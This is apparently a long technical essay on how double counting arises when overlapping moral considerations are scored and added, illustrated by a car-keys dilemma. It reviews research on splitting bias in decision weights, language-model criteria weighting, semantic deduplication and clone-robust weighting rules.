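2. Imagine a base option that is at its worst on everything, and then one further option for each criterion, which is at its best on that criterion and at its worst on the rest.
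3. Rank these imaginary options. Ranking comes first because people repeat their rankings more reliably than their numerical ratings.
4. Give 100 points to the swing that matters most and rate the others against it.
5. Divide each rating by the total, so that the weights sum to 1.

In the car-keys case, the base option might be that the father is driving in the dark only because a relative has ordered him to. The son then asks how much it would matter to remove the danger to other people, remove the danger to his father, or give his father the choice. He keeps the proportions of the earlier scores and gives these changes 100, 55 and 95 points.

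The problem first appears when the son rates self-determination. If he goes back to the base option and asks how much it would matter to respect this right, he will say 95 again. He might notice that he can't picture his father's right being fully respected while his father's autonomy is still overridden, but the procedure doesn't require him to notice. Swing weighting therefore needs a small change to deal with repeats. The son should leave each item at its best level before he rates the next one.

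| Consideration | Swing | Points, starting from the base option each time | Points, with the items above already at their best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of other road users | Tonight's risk to none | 100 | 100 |
| The father's health | Tonight's risk to none | 55 | 55 |
| Autonomy | Overruled to free to decide | 95 | 95 |
| Right to self-determination | Infringed to respected | 95 | 5 |
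| Duty to respect a person's choices | Breached to kept | 95 | 0 |

Hiding the keys scores 155 points in both columns. Leaving them scores 285 in the first column and 100 in the second, so only the second column gives the right verdict.

The right gets 5 points because it may have a little weight of its own. Someone who thinks that rights express a person's status could give it more points. People with different theories of rights can therefore use the same list by asking of each item, "How much does this add, given what you have already counted?"

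When items only partly overlap, the order of rating affects their separate weights but not their total. If the son rates autonomy before dignity, they get 0.72 and 0.20. If he rates dignity first, they get 0.50 and 0.42. The weights add up to 0.92 in both orders, which agrees with the inclusion-exclusion formula.

Analysts can also weight a list hierarchically. They group related items under headings, decide what share of the total weight each heading deserves, and divide that share among its items. If the father's objection deserves 38% of the weight, three statements of it might get about 13% each. Adding a fourth statement would reduce each one's share, but the total for the objection would stay at 38%. However, analysts must first decide which items belong under the same heading.

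### What people do when a criterion is split

Joint weighting works only if people give a repeated consideration almost no weight, and experiments on splitting bias suggest that this is hard. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were broken down in more detail. The researchers found this with several weighting techniques and suggested that detail makes an objective easier to notice and recall.

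Later work mostly agrees. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed 15 studies of biases in weighting. Five focused on splitting, and all the splitting experiments found that the weights changed. Splitting an objective into different parts isn't quite the same as restating it, but the total weight should stay the same in both cases, and in the experiments it didn't.

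The averages hide a lot of variation, though. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that an average over a large group doesn't describe any individual and tends towards equal weights. In a later experiment, which Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example from the same data. One objective's weight averaged 0.53 when people weighted it as a whole and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts, but one participant's weight went only from 0.77 to 0.79.

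Pöyhönen traces much of the bias to the numbers people like to use. If people have to start by giving 10 points to the least important attribute, they might rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. If they have to start by giving 100 to the most important, the same people might choose 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute gets half the weight in the first case and 29% in the second. This is a problem for joint weighting because a consideration that repeats another needs a rating close to zero, and someone who steps down from 100 in tens won't reach a rating that low on a short list.

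Setting weights from ranks alone can produce a splitting bias even when the person is perfectly consistent. A method called SMARTER uses only a person's ranking and averages all the sets of weights that fit it. If someone ranks safety above autonomy, the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If autonomy appears on the list three times, each time ranked below safety, the weight of safety falls to 0.52 and the combined weight of autonomy rises to 0.48, although the person hasn't changed their mind.

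Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposed another explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. They collected two sets of weights from each of a group of employees at an electric utility, one hierarchical and one for all the attributes at once. The results fitted the idea, and the researchers used their model to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias. A simple version of such a model is

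w = (1 − t)/n + t × w*

where *w\** is the weight a person really wants an item to have, *n* is the number of items, and *t* is how far the person adjusts, from 0 to 1. In the car-keys case, the son wants weights of 40% for other people's safety, 22% for his father's health and 38% for autonomy, with nothing for the two repeats. Equal weights would give each item 20% and put 60% against hiding the keys. The son reaches the right verdict if *t* is above about 0.45, so he has to go nearly half the way from equal weights to the ones he wants. That is a fairly forgiving requirement. Scoring the items separately gives the wrong verdict however careful he is.

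People may also be less drawn to equal weights in real decisions. Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. With two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. The results might well be different for a long flat list.

Almost all of these decisions used hierarchical weighting, so they don't directly test what happens when repeats appear together in one list. They do show the opposite tendency, with items in the smallest branch having a higher average weight than items in the largest in 71% of the 103 sets of weights that allowed the comparison. In about a third, the two branches had similar total weights, regardless of how many items each contained.

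Failing to give a heading more weight when it has more items is a bias if the items really differ. If one heading has two items and another has five, all equally important, the second heading should get 2.5 times the weight. But if the five items are five wordings of one concern, the extra items deserve no extra weight, and people's failure to add any gives the right result. Hierarchical weighting is therefore safer when items repeat a concern, though it is more likely to underweight headings whose items are separate concerns. Marttunen and colleagues caution that nobody can observe a person's true weights, so some of what looks like bias in their data may be honest opinion.

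Small leftover weights can also add up. In three of the decisions, which had between 17 and 27 items, the five to eight lightest items together weighed as much as the heaviest one. A son who gives each repeat "almost nothing" may therefore still double count noticeably if he lists eight repeats rather than two.

A few procedures seem to help:

- Judging whole options. Weber and colleagues found somewhat less bias when people judged complete options and the researchers worked out the weights from those judgments.
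- Hiding the detail at first. Some analysts don't show people the parts of an objective until they have weighted the main objectives. This seems sensible, but it is an attempted remedy more than a proven one.
- Teaching people about the method. Pöyhönen reports less bias after training, but from small preliminary groups. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias has appeared even among people who had instructions to avoid it.
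- Checking during the weighting. Pöyhönen recommends that an analyst ask extra questions, such as what happens to the weights if one attribute is divided, and go over any inconsistency with the person.

### Weights from a language model

A language model could do the weighting instead, and researchers already use models to weight criteria for grading answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem of overlap. In one example, an answer that only recommends longer opening hours satisfies three overlapping criteria and beats an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks.

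Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has a model compare the criteria two at a time:

1. The model sees the user's request, the full list of criteria and one pair, and says which of the two should carry more weight, or that neither should.
2. It judges each pair again in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both judgments agree.
3. The winner of a pair gets a fixed ratio α over the loser, such as 2. If neither wins, the ratio is 1.
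4. The system puts the ratios into a table and computes weights that fit them as well as possible. (Mathematically, these are the table's principal eigenvector.)
5. If the judgments conflict too much, for example because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model reviews them all once more.

The researchers tested the weights on six sets of paired answers with known preferences. The largest relative gain over equal weights was 5.79%, on a set about following precise instructions, where the share of preferences predicted correctly rose from 72.0% to 76.2%. Gains on the other five sets were between 1.6% and 5.1%. The method also did better than the other weighting methods in the comparison, including one that gives less weight to correlated criteria. They chose α and the conflict threshold separately for each set, which may slightly inflate the results, although accuracy was stable once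 α was at least 2.

Setting all the weights at once worked much worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for every weight in a single response, its accuracy was between 1.2% below and 1.1% above that of equal weights. Averaging several such responses helped. GPT-4.1 also did worse when it compared all the pairs in one response. On one set, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, the result is a problem for the argument for joint weighting, which relies on the fact that a model can only share weight among repeats if it considers them together.

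### Why comparing pairs doesn't remove repeats

Judging which of two criteria matters more is different from judging how much one adds to the other. In the car-keys case, if a model ranks other people's safety above autonomy and autonomy above the father's health, it will presumably rank self-determination and the duty of respect in the same place as autonomy, because all three are the same objection. All three therefore get the same weight. If the model is asked to compare two of them and answers "neither" because they overlap, the system gives them equal weights but doesn't make them share one weight.

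The prompt that Yang and colleagues used does include a rule against repeats. It tells the model to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement. They didn't test the rule separately, but one can work out what it would do if a model followed it perfectly. With α at 2, the share of the total weight that goes to the father's objection is:

| Items stating the objection | Equal weights | Pairs, ignoring the rule | Pairs, following the rule |
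| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 71% | 68% | 55% |

The correct share is 38%, and anything above 50% reverses the verdict. The rule restores the correct verdict when the objection appears three times in the list, but not when it appears five times. Under the rule, each repeat loses to the father's health, and the resulting penalty depends on α, not on the number of repeats. The rule also penalises the first statement of the objection, since each statement duplicates the others.

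Much of the 5.79% gain could come from giving less weight to trivial criteria, such as a friendly closing line, so the gain doesn't show that the method corrects overlap.

### An experiment on sharing weight

One can test directly whether a model lowers an item's weight when a restatement of it is also on the list. The insertion test described earlier kept the other scores fixed, but here the model should weight the whole list afresh each time:

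1. Take a list on which each concern appears once, and have the model divide 100 points among the items.
2. Add a restatement of one item, after people have confirmed that it says nothing new. In a fresh session, have the model divide 100 points among the items on the longer list.
3. Do the same with a new and separate consideration in place of the restatement.
4. Repeat all this with the items in different orders, since a model's numerical ratings can vary from run to run.

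Let w₀ be the concern's share when it appears once, and w₁ and w₂ the shares of the two statements when both appear. If the model treats the restatement as a new item of equal importance, their joint share should be 2w₀/(1 + w₀). The degree of double counting is then

D = (w₁ + w₂ − w₀) / (2w₀/(1 + w₀) − w₀)

which is 0 if the two statements share the original weight and 1 if the model counts the concern twice in full. For a concern with a 38% share, full double counting would raise the share to 55%. If the model gave the pair 45%, D would be about 0.4.

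The separate consideration in step 3 is there to catch a model that scores well by splitting the weight of any items that sound alike. The father's safety and other people's safety would make a good pair for this. It would also help to compare four instructions on the same lists: weight everything at once, do so with a warning about overlap, compare items in pairs, and say what each item adds to those already counted. If only the last instruction gave a low D, the model could recognise overlap but would need a prompt to act on it.

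## Merging items that say the same thing

Repeated items can be merged before their scores are added, instead of having a model share one weight among them. If the three statements of the father's objection become one item, ordinary addition gives the right total. Kaleido already has a filter for duplicates, but all three statements would get through it.

### Kaleido's filter

Once Kaleido has scored its 100 candidates for relevance, the algorithm that Sorensen and colleagues wrote builds the list as follows:

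1. Sort the candidates from most to least relevant, and start with an empty list.
2. Take the next candidate. Discard it if its relevance is below the threshold for its type (value, right or duty).
3. Compare it with the items of the same type that are already on the list. One comparison measures how many words they share. The other uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, and measures the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is close to 1 for texts on similar subjects.
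4. Add the candidate only if its highest word overlap and its highest cosine similarity are both below their limits.
5. Go back to step 2 until no candidates remain.

Because of the sorting, the most relevant wording in each type survives and later paraphrases of it drop out. The weakness is in step 3, which compares values only with values, rights only with rights and duties only with duties. In the car-keys case the filter might work like this (the scores and the outcomes of the comparisons are invented):

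| Candidate | Relevance | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of other road users (value) | 0.95 | Nothing | Kept |
| Autonomy (value) | 0.90 | Safety of other road users | Kept |
| Right to self-determination | 0.90 | Nothing | Kept |
| Duty to respect a person's choices | 0.90 | Nothing | Kept |
| Personal autonomy (value) | 0.88 | Safety of other road users, autonomy | Dropped |
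| The father's health (value) | 0.60 | Safety of other road users, autonomy | Kept |

The filter excludes "Personal autonomy", but the total is still −0.98. The filter has nothing to compare the first right and the first duty with, so it adds them to the list whenever they are relevant enough, however closely they restate a value.

The same pattern appears in Kaleido's published output for "Gambling with my boss". The list includes the value "Professionalism", a "Right to work in a safe and professional environment" and a "Duty to maintain a professional relationship with your boss". These are three of the six items that oppose the gambling.

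The filter can also remove too much within a type. In short phrases, shared words are a crude guide to shared meaning. The usual measure, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Right to life" and "Right to property" score 0.67, while "Right to life" and "Right not to be killed" score only 0.50, even though they are closer in meaning. The filter also ignores valence, so it can drop an item with the opposite valence to the one it resembles.

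### What the test of the filter measured

Sorensen and colleagues ran Kaleido with and without the similarity filter and had crowdworkers compare each version's lists with GPT-4's. Removing the filter lowered Kaleido's overall win rate from 55.5% to 50.0%, its coverage win rate from 65.1% to 60.5%, and its accuracy win rate from 58.9% to 52.9%.

This is some evidence, though not very strong, that people dislike repetitive lists. The test used 200 situations with two raters each, which gives 400 judgments per version and a standard error of about 2.5 points for each win rate. Across the whole study, the two raters agreed on the overall preference only 57% of the time.

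The lists also averaged 8.2 items in both versions. Removing a filter should make lists longer, so the team presumably changed another setting to keep their length the same. In that case, repeats took places that other considerations would have filled, and the raters may have objected more to the absence of those considerations than to the repeats.

The result is weak evidence about verdicts, because raters saw the items without explanations or valences and couldn't tell whether the repeats were mostly on one side. Raters also seem to have liked long lists, since a setting that produced about 11 items won 58.0% of the time.

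The team chose the filter's thresholds to make Kaleido's lists as similar in wording as possible to GPT-4's, not to improve verdicts. But GPT-4 often wrote a right and then a duty that restated it, so a filter that removed such pairs would have matched GPT-4's lists less well. On the test data, the filter raised the match only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For an additive verdict, it would make more sense to have people mark which items on a few hundred lists express the same concern, and to tune the thresholds to match their judgments.

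### Comparing across types

The smallest fix is to compare each candidate with everything on the list, whatever its type. This would catch the case in which Kaleido listed "Compassion" as both a value and a duty. But "Autonomy", "Right to self-determination" and "Duty to respect a person's choices" have almost no words in common, so catching their overlap would depend on the sentence encoder.

Encoders capture the topic of a sentence better than a crucial difference within that topic. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested one by taking correct answers to factual questions and changing only the key fact, as one might replace Paris with Madrid in a sentence about the capital of France. Over 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity between the right answer and the wrong one was 0.91.

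The crucial detail in a moral consideration is often whose interest is at stake. "The father's safety on the road" and "Other people's safety on the road" are worded almost identically, but they are separate concerns. A threshold loose enough to merge the three autonomy items may well also merge these two.

### Grouping by mutual entailment

A stricter method tests whether each of two sentences follows from the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used it to measure how sure a language model is of an answer. If the model says "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" most of the rest, it is surer than a count of the different wordings would suggest. Their procedure groups the answers:

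1. Take two answers and put the question in front of each, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement.
2. Use a smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, to classify whether the second answer follows from the first.
3. Do the same in the other direction.
4. Put the answers in one group only if each follows from the other.

If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, so the procedure compares a new answer with just one member of each existing group. When the researchers checked the classifier against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

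To use this for moral considerations, one has to turn each item into a sentence about the case. "Autonomy" doesn't entail anything, so it would have to become something like "Hiding the keys overrides the father's decision about his own life." Kaleido already generates an explanation for each item, which could serve as the sentence.

Some overlaps would still get through. On Hohfeld's account, the father's right and his son's duty to him entail each other, but interest and status theorists disagree about whether the value of autonomy entails the right. Bill's two vaccines would also remain separate, since getting one doesn't imply that he gets the other. A one-way entailment can still help identify a specific item listed beside a general one, such as "severe pain" beside "pain".

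Entailment models also fail to match wordings that people would treat as the same. Hoche and colleagues paired correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming the capital of France, and the pairs scored 0.29 on average. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals, which the entailment method separates because one adds "like humans and dogs". Kaleido's explanations vary in the same way, since each usually adds a detail or two.

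These low scores come from pairs that the researchers picked to be difficult. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used a more ordinary mix in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, where they compared several methods with a person's grouping of short answers. On questions where the answers didn't all mean the same thing, an entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. Encoders scored between 66% and 82%, depending mainly on how close two answers had to be to count as the same. Newer language models would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini. But all these tests used factual questions, and agreement on moral items could be much lower.

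Hoche and colleagues improved on this by training their own encoder, which reads each answer together with the question. They assumed that all correct answers to a factual question mean the same thing, so they treated two correct answers as a matching pair, and a correct and an incorrect answer as a non-matching pair. Pairs of considerations can't be labeled this way, because every consideration on a good list is correct and most of them should stay separate.

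*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links every pair of answers that entail each other and treats everything connected by a chain of links as one group. This would be harmless if the classifier made no mistakes, but a single wrong link between "Autonomy" and "The father's health" would put both sides of the car-keys case into one group. Requiring every pair in a group to match is safer, though it will leave some repeats unmerged.

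### Asking whether an item adds anything

A language model can judge two items by whatever standard its prompt describes. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a project that did this with values people had expressed in conversations with a chatbot. For each person's value, the system wrote a short card, used an encoder to find similar cards in a shared pool, and then had a language model decide whether any of them was the same value. Two of the conditions for merging were that:

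- the cards are about equally general and detailed;
- the people who wrote them would regard any difference in what the cards tell someone to pay attention to as an oversight, and would agree to correct both.

Using an encoder to make a shortlist and a language model to decide is sensible, because a loose threshold does little harm if a more careful check follows. The condition about generality is less suitable for an additive list. It prevents a general item from absorbing a specific one, but it also leaves both on the list, so the part they share is counted twice.

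For a verdict, the prompt could put the question that also helped with joint weighting, which is how much one item adds once the other already counts. The model has to answer it in both directions:

| Does B add anything to A? | Does A add anything to B? | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Merge them |
| No | Yes | Keep A, which already covers B |
| Yes | No | Keep B, which already covers A |
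| Yes | Yes | Keep both |

This handles Bill's vaccines correctly, since neither adds anything to the other. It also avoids a fault in the rubric prompt mentioned earlier, which treated narrower and broader items alike. A list of eight items has 28 pairs, so it needs 56 questions, which is a manageable number. The last row covers both separate considerations and partial overlaps, such as autonomy and dignity. If two items partly overlap, the total is wrong whether they are merged or both kept.

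A model's answers will sometimes be wrong, so it would be worth checking a sample with the defeat test, by changing the facts so that one item no longer applies.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Missing a repeat and merging two separate concerns can affect the verdict differently. In the car-keys case, missing one repeat of the father's objection reverses the verdict. Suppose instead that the system merges the autonomy items correctly but also merges the father's health with the safety of other road users, because both are about getting hurt. If the merged item keeps the higher score, the total is 0.76 − 0.72 = +0.04, so the verdict is still right, but by a small margin.

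Recording who is affected would prevent some false merges. Each item could carry a note such as "father" or "other road users", and the system would never merge items with different notes. The note has to name the person who is owed something. If it named whoever has the right or the duty, the father's right and the son's duty would get different notes and stay separate, although they describe the same relation. A matching note isn't enough to justify a merge, since the father's health and his autonomy are separate considerations that would both be marked "father".

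Comparing valence is another easy check, since two statements of the same concern should both support or both oppose the action. If "Safety" supports hiding the keys because of the crash risk, and "Right to safety" opposes it because the father might need the car in an emergency, then despite their similar names they aren't repeats.

### Scoring the merged item

A merged item needs a score. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of a group's members, so "Paris" at 0.5 and "It's Paris" at 0.4 together get 0.9. This is right for probabilities because the model gives only one of the answers at a time. For moral considerations, adding the members' scores would bring back the double counting.

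When the three autonomy items all contribute −0.72, the highest score and the mean are the same, and either gives the correct total of +0.46. The choice matters when the scores differ. Say that a model gives the three items −0.90, −0.72 and −0.30, and that it gives −0.80 to a single new item covering all three. The last column leaves out the father's health, as if the only danger were to other people:

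| Score for the merged item | Objection | Total | Total without the father's health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum (no merging) | −1.92 | −0.74 | −1.16 |
| Highest | −0.90 | +0.28 | −0.14 |
| Mean | −0.64 | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Scored afresh | −0.80 | +0.38 | −0.04 |

When both supporting considerations are on the list, all three ways of scoring the merged item give the right verdict. No single item can contribute more than 1, so hiding the keys wins by at least 0.18. In the closer case, taking the mean gives a different verdict from the other two ways.

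If repeated items are merged by taking the score furthest from zero, a weak restatement can't change the result. But if scores contain random errors, the highest of several tends to be too high, and more so as the number of repeats grows. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of three scores for the same concern is on average about 0.08 too high, and the highest of eight about 0.14. Repetition therefore still adds some weight, though far less than in a sum.

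The mean doesn't grow with the number of repeats, and it evens out random errors, but a badly worded restatement lowers it. An item such as "Duty to be polite to one's father" might get a low score, and if the system merged it with autonomy, the merged objection would weigh less than autonomy would alone.

Scoring afresh means writing one item that states the whole concern and having the model score it. Of the three methods, only this one can work for partial overlap. In the earlier example, autonomy and dignity have weights of 0.72 and 0.50 and should weigh 0.92 together, but the higher score is 0.72 and the mean is 0.61. However, Kaleido's relevance score estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed the item, so a long, carefully combined statement may score lower than a familiar phrase like "Autonomy".

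Kaleido's own filter instead keeps the item with the highest relevance, whatever its valence. In the biking example, the right to choose one's mode of transport had a relevance of 1.00 but mostly an "either" valence, so it contributed only 0.26. If the filter keeps an item like that and removes the rest of its group, most of the concern's weight is lost.

### Whether repetition is a sign of importance

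Fu and colleagues argue against merging similar items in their work on grading criteria. A language model writes criteria in five roles, and the system removes a criterion only if the same text appeared earlier in the combined list. They decided against having a language model merge criteria with similar meanings for two reasons. Merging would add another model judgment, which may be biased. It would also hide when several roles had independently stressed the same requirement, which can be a sign that the requirement is important.

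They also tested having a language model consolidate the criteria instead. Across five models, this lowered accuracy at picking the better answer by 5 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and by 8 to 15 on another. The smallest model fell from 51.2% to 46.2% on the first and from 55.1% to 47.1% on the second.

Those drops are large, but some of the loss may come from deleting useful, distinct criteria, because the consolidation prompt did more than merge repeats. It also required the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other, and to return no more than 20 in total. Five roles with three to seven criteria each can produce up to 35. In a moral list, deleting both sides of a contradiction could remove the conflict that the son is trying to resolve.

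Repeated criteria can also help with grading for reasons unrelated to importance. A language model answers each criterion with yes or no and sometimes gets it wrong, so checking the same thing in three wordings averages out some of the errors. A longer list also produces fewer ties, and the first benchmark counts a tie between a good answer and a bad one as a mistake. Scoring a concern in three wordings, then counting the mean once, keeps both benefits without giving the concern three times the weight.

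If five people who haven't spoken to each other all object that the father should decide for himself, the son has good reason to take the objection more seriously. Their agreement is evidence about how much weight the objection deserves, but they have still raised only one objection.

Suppose major concerns weigh 0.8, minor ones weigh 0.3, and the two kinds are equally common. Each person mentions a given major concern 90% of the time and a given minor one 45% of the time. After one mention, the odds that the concern is major are 2 to 1, and its expected weight is 0.63. After five independent people mention it, the odds are 32 to 1 and the expected weight is 0.78. Adding the concern once per mention would instead give it 5 × 0.63, or about 3.2, which is four times the maximum weight of a concern.

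So repetition may justify raising the merged item's score, but only within the range allowed for one item. In the car-keys case, the father's objection would have to weigh more than 1.18 to reverse the verdict, but the scale stops at 1, so no amount of agreement about its importance could justify the total of −0.98.

### Whether the roles are independent

The calculation also assumed that the five people were independent. If they always mention the same things, four of the mentions add no information and the expected weight stays at 0.63. In Fu and colleagues' system, a single model plays every role and sees the same question and sample answer each time.

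The instructions for the roles overlap too. The AI researcher's prompt covers calibration, meaning whether an answer is as confident as it should be. The linguist's prompt covers "appropriate hedging and certainty calibration", and the domain expert's covers whether the answer "knows what it doesn't know", in nearly those words. If all three roles then write a criterion about overconfidence, that is partly because the researchers put calibration into all three prompts.

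The roles do help. Fu and colleagues compared their system with one that generated criteria five times from a single general viewpoint and removed exact duplicates in the same way. With the smallest model, the single-viewpoint version scored 43.9% and 45.1% on the two benchmarks, against 51.2% and 55.1% for the five roles. The researchers credit the difference to the variety of criteria from different roles. This supports using several roles to find considerations that one viewpoint would miss, but not counting a consideration twice when two roles produce it.

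Researchers could directly test whether agreement between roles indicates importance. *MOREBENCH* has thousands of criteria that experts weighted by hand. A model could write considerations for the same dilemmas in several roles, and researchers could check whether the considerations that more roles mention match criteria with higher expert weights. They would need to control for the weight the model gives each consideration in a single role, since the count might otherwise add no information beyond that weight.

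A system that merges items can still keep a record of agreement. In the project that collected values from conversations, the researchers found out which people shared a value by merging the cards, and people then voted on the merged cards. A moral list could likewise show "Autonomy" once, with a note that it also appeared as a right and as a duty. The note would also help with Fu and colleagues' worry about bias, because a user who thinks the right has its own weight could see the merge and undo it.

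## Discounting overlap without deleting items

Merging suits exact repeats but not partial overlaps, such as autonomy and dignity. Another approach is to keep every item and give each one less weight the more it resembles the others. The user can still read the whole list, and nobody has to decide whether two items are "the same".

### Weights that shrink with similarity

Rules of this kind come from work on other lists with near-copies. Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and many of those answers may be almost identical. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that when scores are learned from such choices in the standard way, adding one near-copy can noticeably change them. In a small demonstration with descriptions of Paris and simulated raters, extra near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance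 to art.

Their remedy treats each answer as a point in a space and weights it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. With this weighting, the scores for Paris stayed about the same with or without the copies. But near-copies can divide their joint share very unequally. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, the answers are three corners of a square, and the corner at (1, 1) has 37.5% of the weight. After a near-copy joins it at (0.9, 1), the copy has 39.5% and the original 2.5%. The unequal split does little harm if the two have nearly equal scores, which the researchers assume. But if a model scored autonomy at −0.90 and a restatement of it at −0.30, the total would depend on which got the larger share.

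Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise this unevenness and propose a rule they call local voting. It needs a distance between items and a radius *r*:

1. Place each item as a point in a space, with similar items close together.
2. Draw a ball of radius *r* around each item. On a line, this is an interval that extends *r* to either side.
3. Treat every location inside at least one ball as a voter. It has one vote, which it splits equally among all the items within distance *r*.
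4. Give each item a weight equal to its share of all the votes.

As a formula, the weight of item *x* is

w(x) = (1/M) ∫ 1/N(z) dz

where the integral runs over all locations *z* in the ball around *x*, N(z) is the number of items within distance *r* of *z*, and M is the volume that all the balls cover together.

In the car-keys case, with the items placed on a line and *r* set to 1, the father's health is at 0, the safety of other road users is at 10, and the three statements of the father's objection are at 20, 20.2 and 20.4. An isolated item collects all the votes from an interval of length 2. The three statements together cover the interval from 19 to 21.4, which has length 2.4, and they split most of it three ways. If an isolated item counts as 1, the three statements count as 0.42, 0.37 and 0.42, or 1.2 in total. The verdict is then 1.18 − 1.2 × 0.72 = +0.32, which correctly favours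 hiding the keys.

The rule works because a location inside several balls still counts only once. It can also handle an item that overlaps with two others that are separate from each other. Suppose the father's safety is at 0 and other people's safety is at 2, so their intervals only touch. A general "safety" item at 1 overlaps with both but adds no new locations. The two specific items each get a weight of 0.75 and the general one gets 0.5, so the total is still 2.

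### What the similarity rule needs

Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that the user supplies a suitable distance, but choosing one is the hard part for moral items. Suppose a sentence encoder places the father's health only 0.5 away from other people's safety, because both are about road accidents. The rule then discounts two separate concerns because their descriptions are similar. Each weight drops to 0.625, the support for hiding the keys falls from 1.18 to 0.74, and the total becomes −0.13.

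The total also depends on the radius. With *r* at 0.1, the three statements of the objection share no votes, and the total returns to −0.98. Averaging the weights over a range of radii, which the researchers also allow, makes the effect of this choice less abrupt. Encoders often use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where balls overlap much less than on a line. The balls around two items a fifth of a radius apart overlap by 90% on a line but only about 0.2% in 1,000 dimensions. A user would have to choose a much larger radius or reduce the number of dimensions first.

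Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stricter guarantee, that near-copies together always keep the weight the original had, conflicts with treating near-copies alike. For example, one item may be isolated while three others are close together. If the three are equally far apart, they should share half the weight equally, so each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count as one item, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. But as all three move closer together, the two arrangements become almost the same, while the weights stay different.

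Local voting gives up the strict guarantee, because a copy can take some weight from a neighbour that partly overlaps with it. Items more than 2*r* away are hardly affected. If autonomy (−0.72) and dignity (−0.50) are one radius apart on a line, they contribute −0.915 together. Adding an exact copy of autonomy changes this to −0.933, a difference of only −0.018, compared with −0.72 in a plain sum.

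### How Recursive Rubric Decomposition uses correlation

Correlation between scores is another possible basis for a discount. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* uses it in a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which writes criteria for deciding which of two answers is better:

1. A language model reads the task and eight sample answers, and proposes a first set of criteria.
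2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, since a criterion that many answers meet does little to separate them.
3. One filter drops criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The other, a redundancy filter, applies the overlap rule described earlier.
4. The cycle stops when the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. The system weights the remaining criteria to allow for any correlation between them.

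On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew from 7.4 to about 20. The redundancy filter compares criteria by meaning and removes redundant ones outright, as merging does. The weights account for correlation among the remaining criteria.

The weights come from a bound on how often the weighted vote picks the wrong answer. Each criterion votes for one answer or the other. Its edge, μ, is how strongly its votes lean towards the better answer on average, and the rest of the variation in its votes is noise. If the noise is equally large whichever answer is better, then

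P(wrong) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

where *w* is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The top of the fraction is the square of the combined edge, and the bottom is twice the variance of the combined noise. With *m* equally weighted criteria that all have edge μ, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ with each other, the bound becomes

exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

Doubling the number of criteria doubles the exponent if they are uncorrelated, but if their correlation is ρ, the last factor cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many criteria the model writes. Suppose the edge is half the standard deviation of the noise. Twenty uncorrelated criteria then have an error rate of at most 8%. If their correlation is 0.3, the bound rises to 69%, which doesn't guarantee that they do better than a coin toss.

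### How much the weights helped

The team tested the method on JudgeBench, which has pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. With GPT-4o as the judge, the percentages of correct choices over 350 pairs were:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No criteria | 55.6 |
| Criteria written from the task alone | 42.9 |
| Criteria written with sample answers in view | 66.8 |
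| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, weights from a language model | 72.4 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 |

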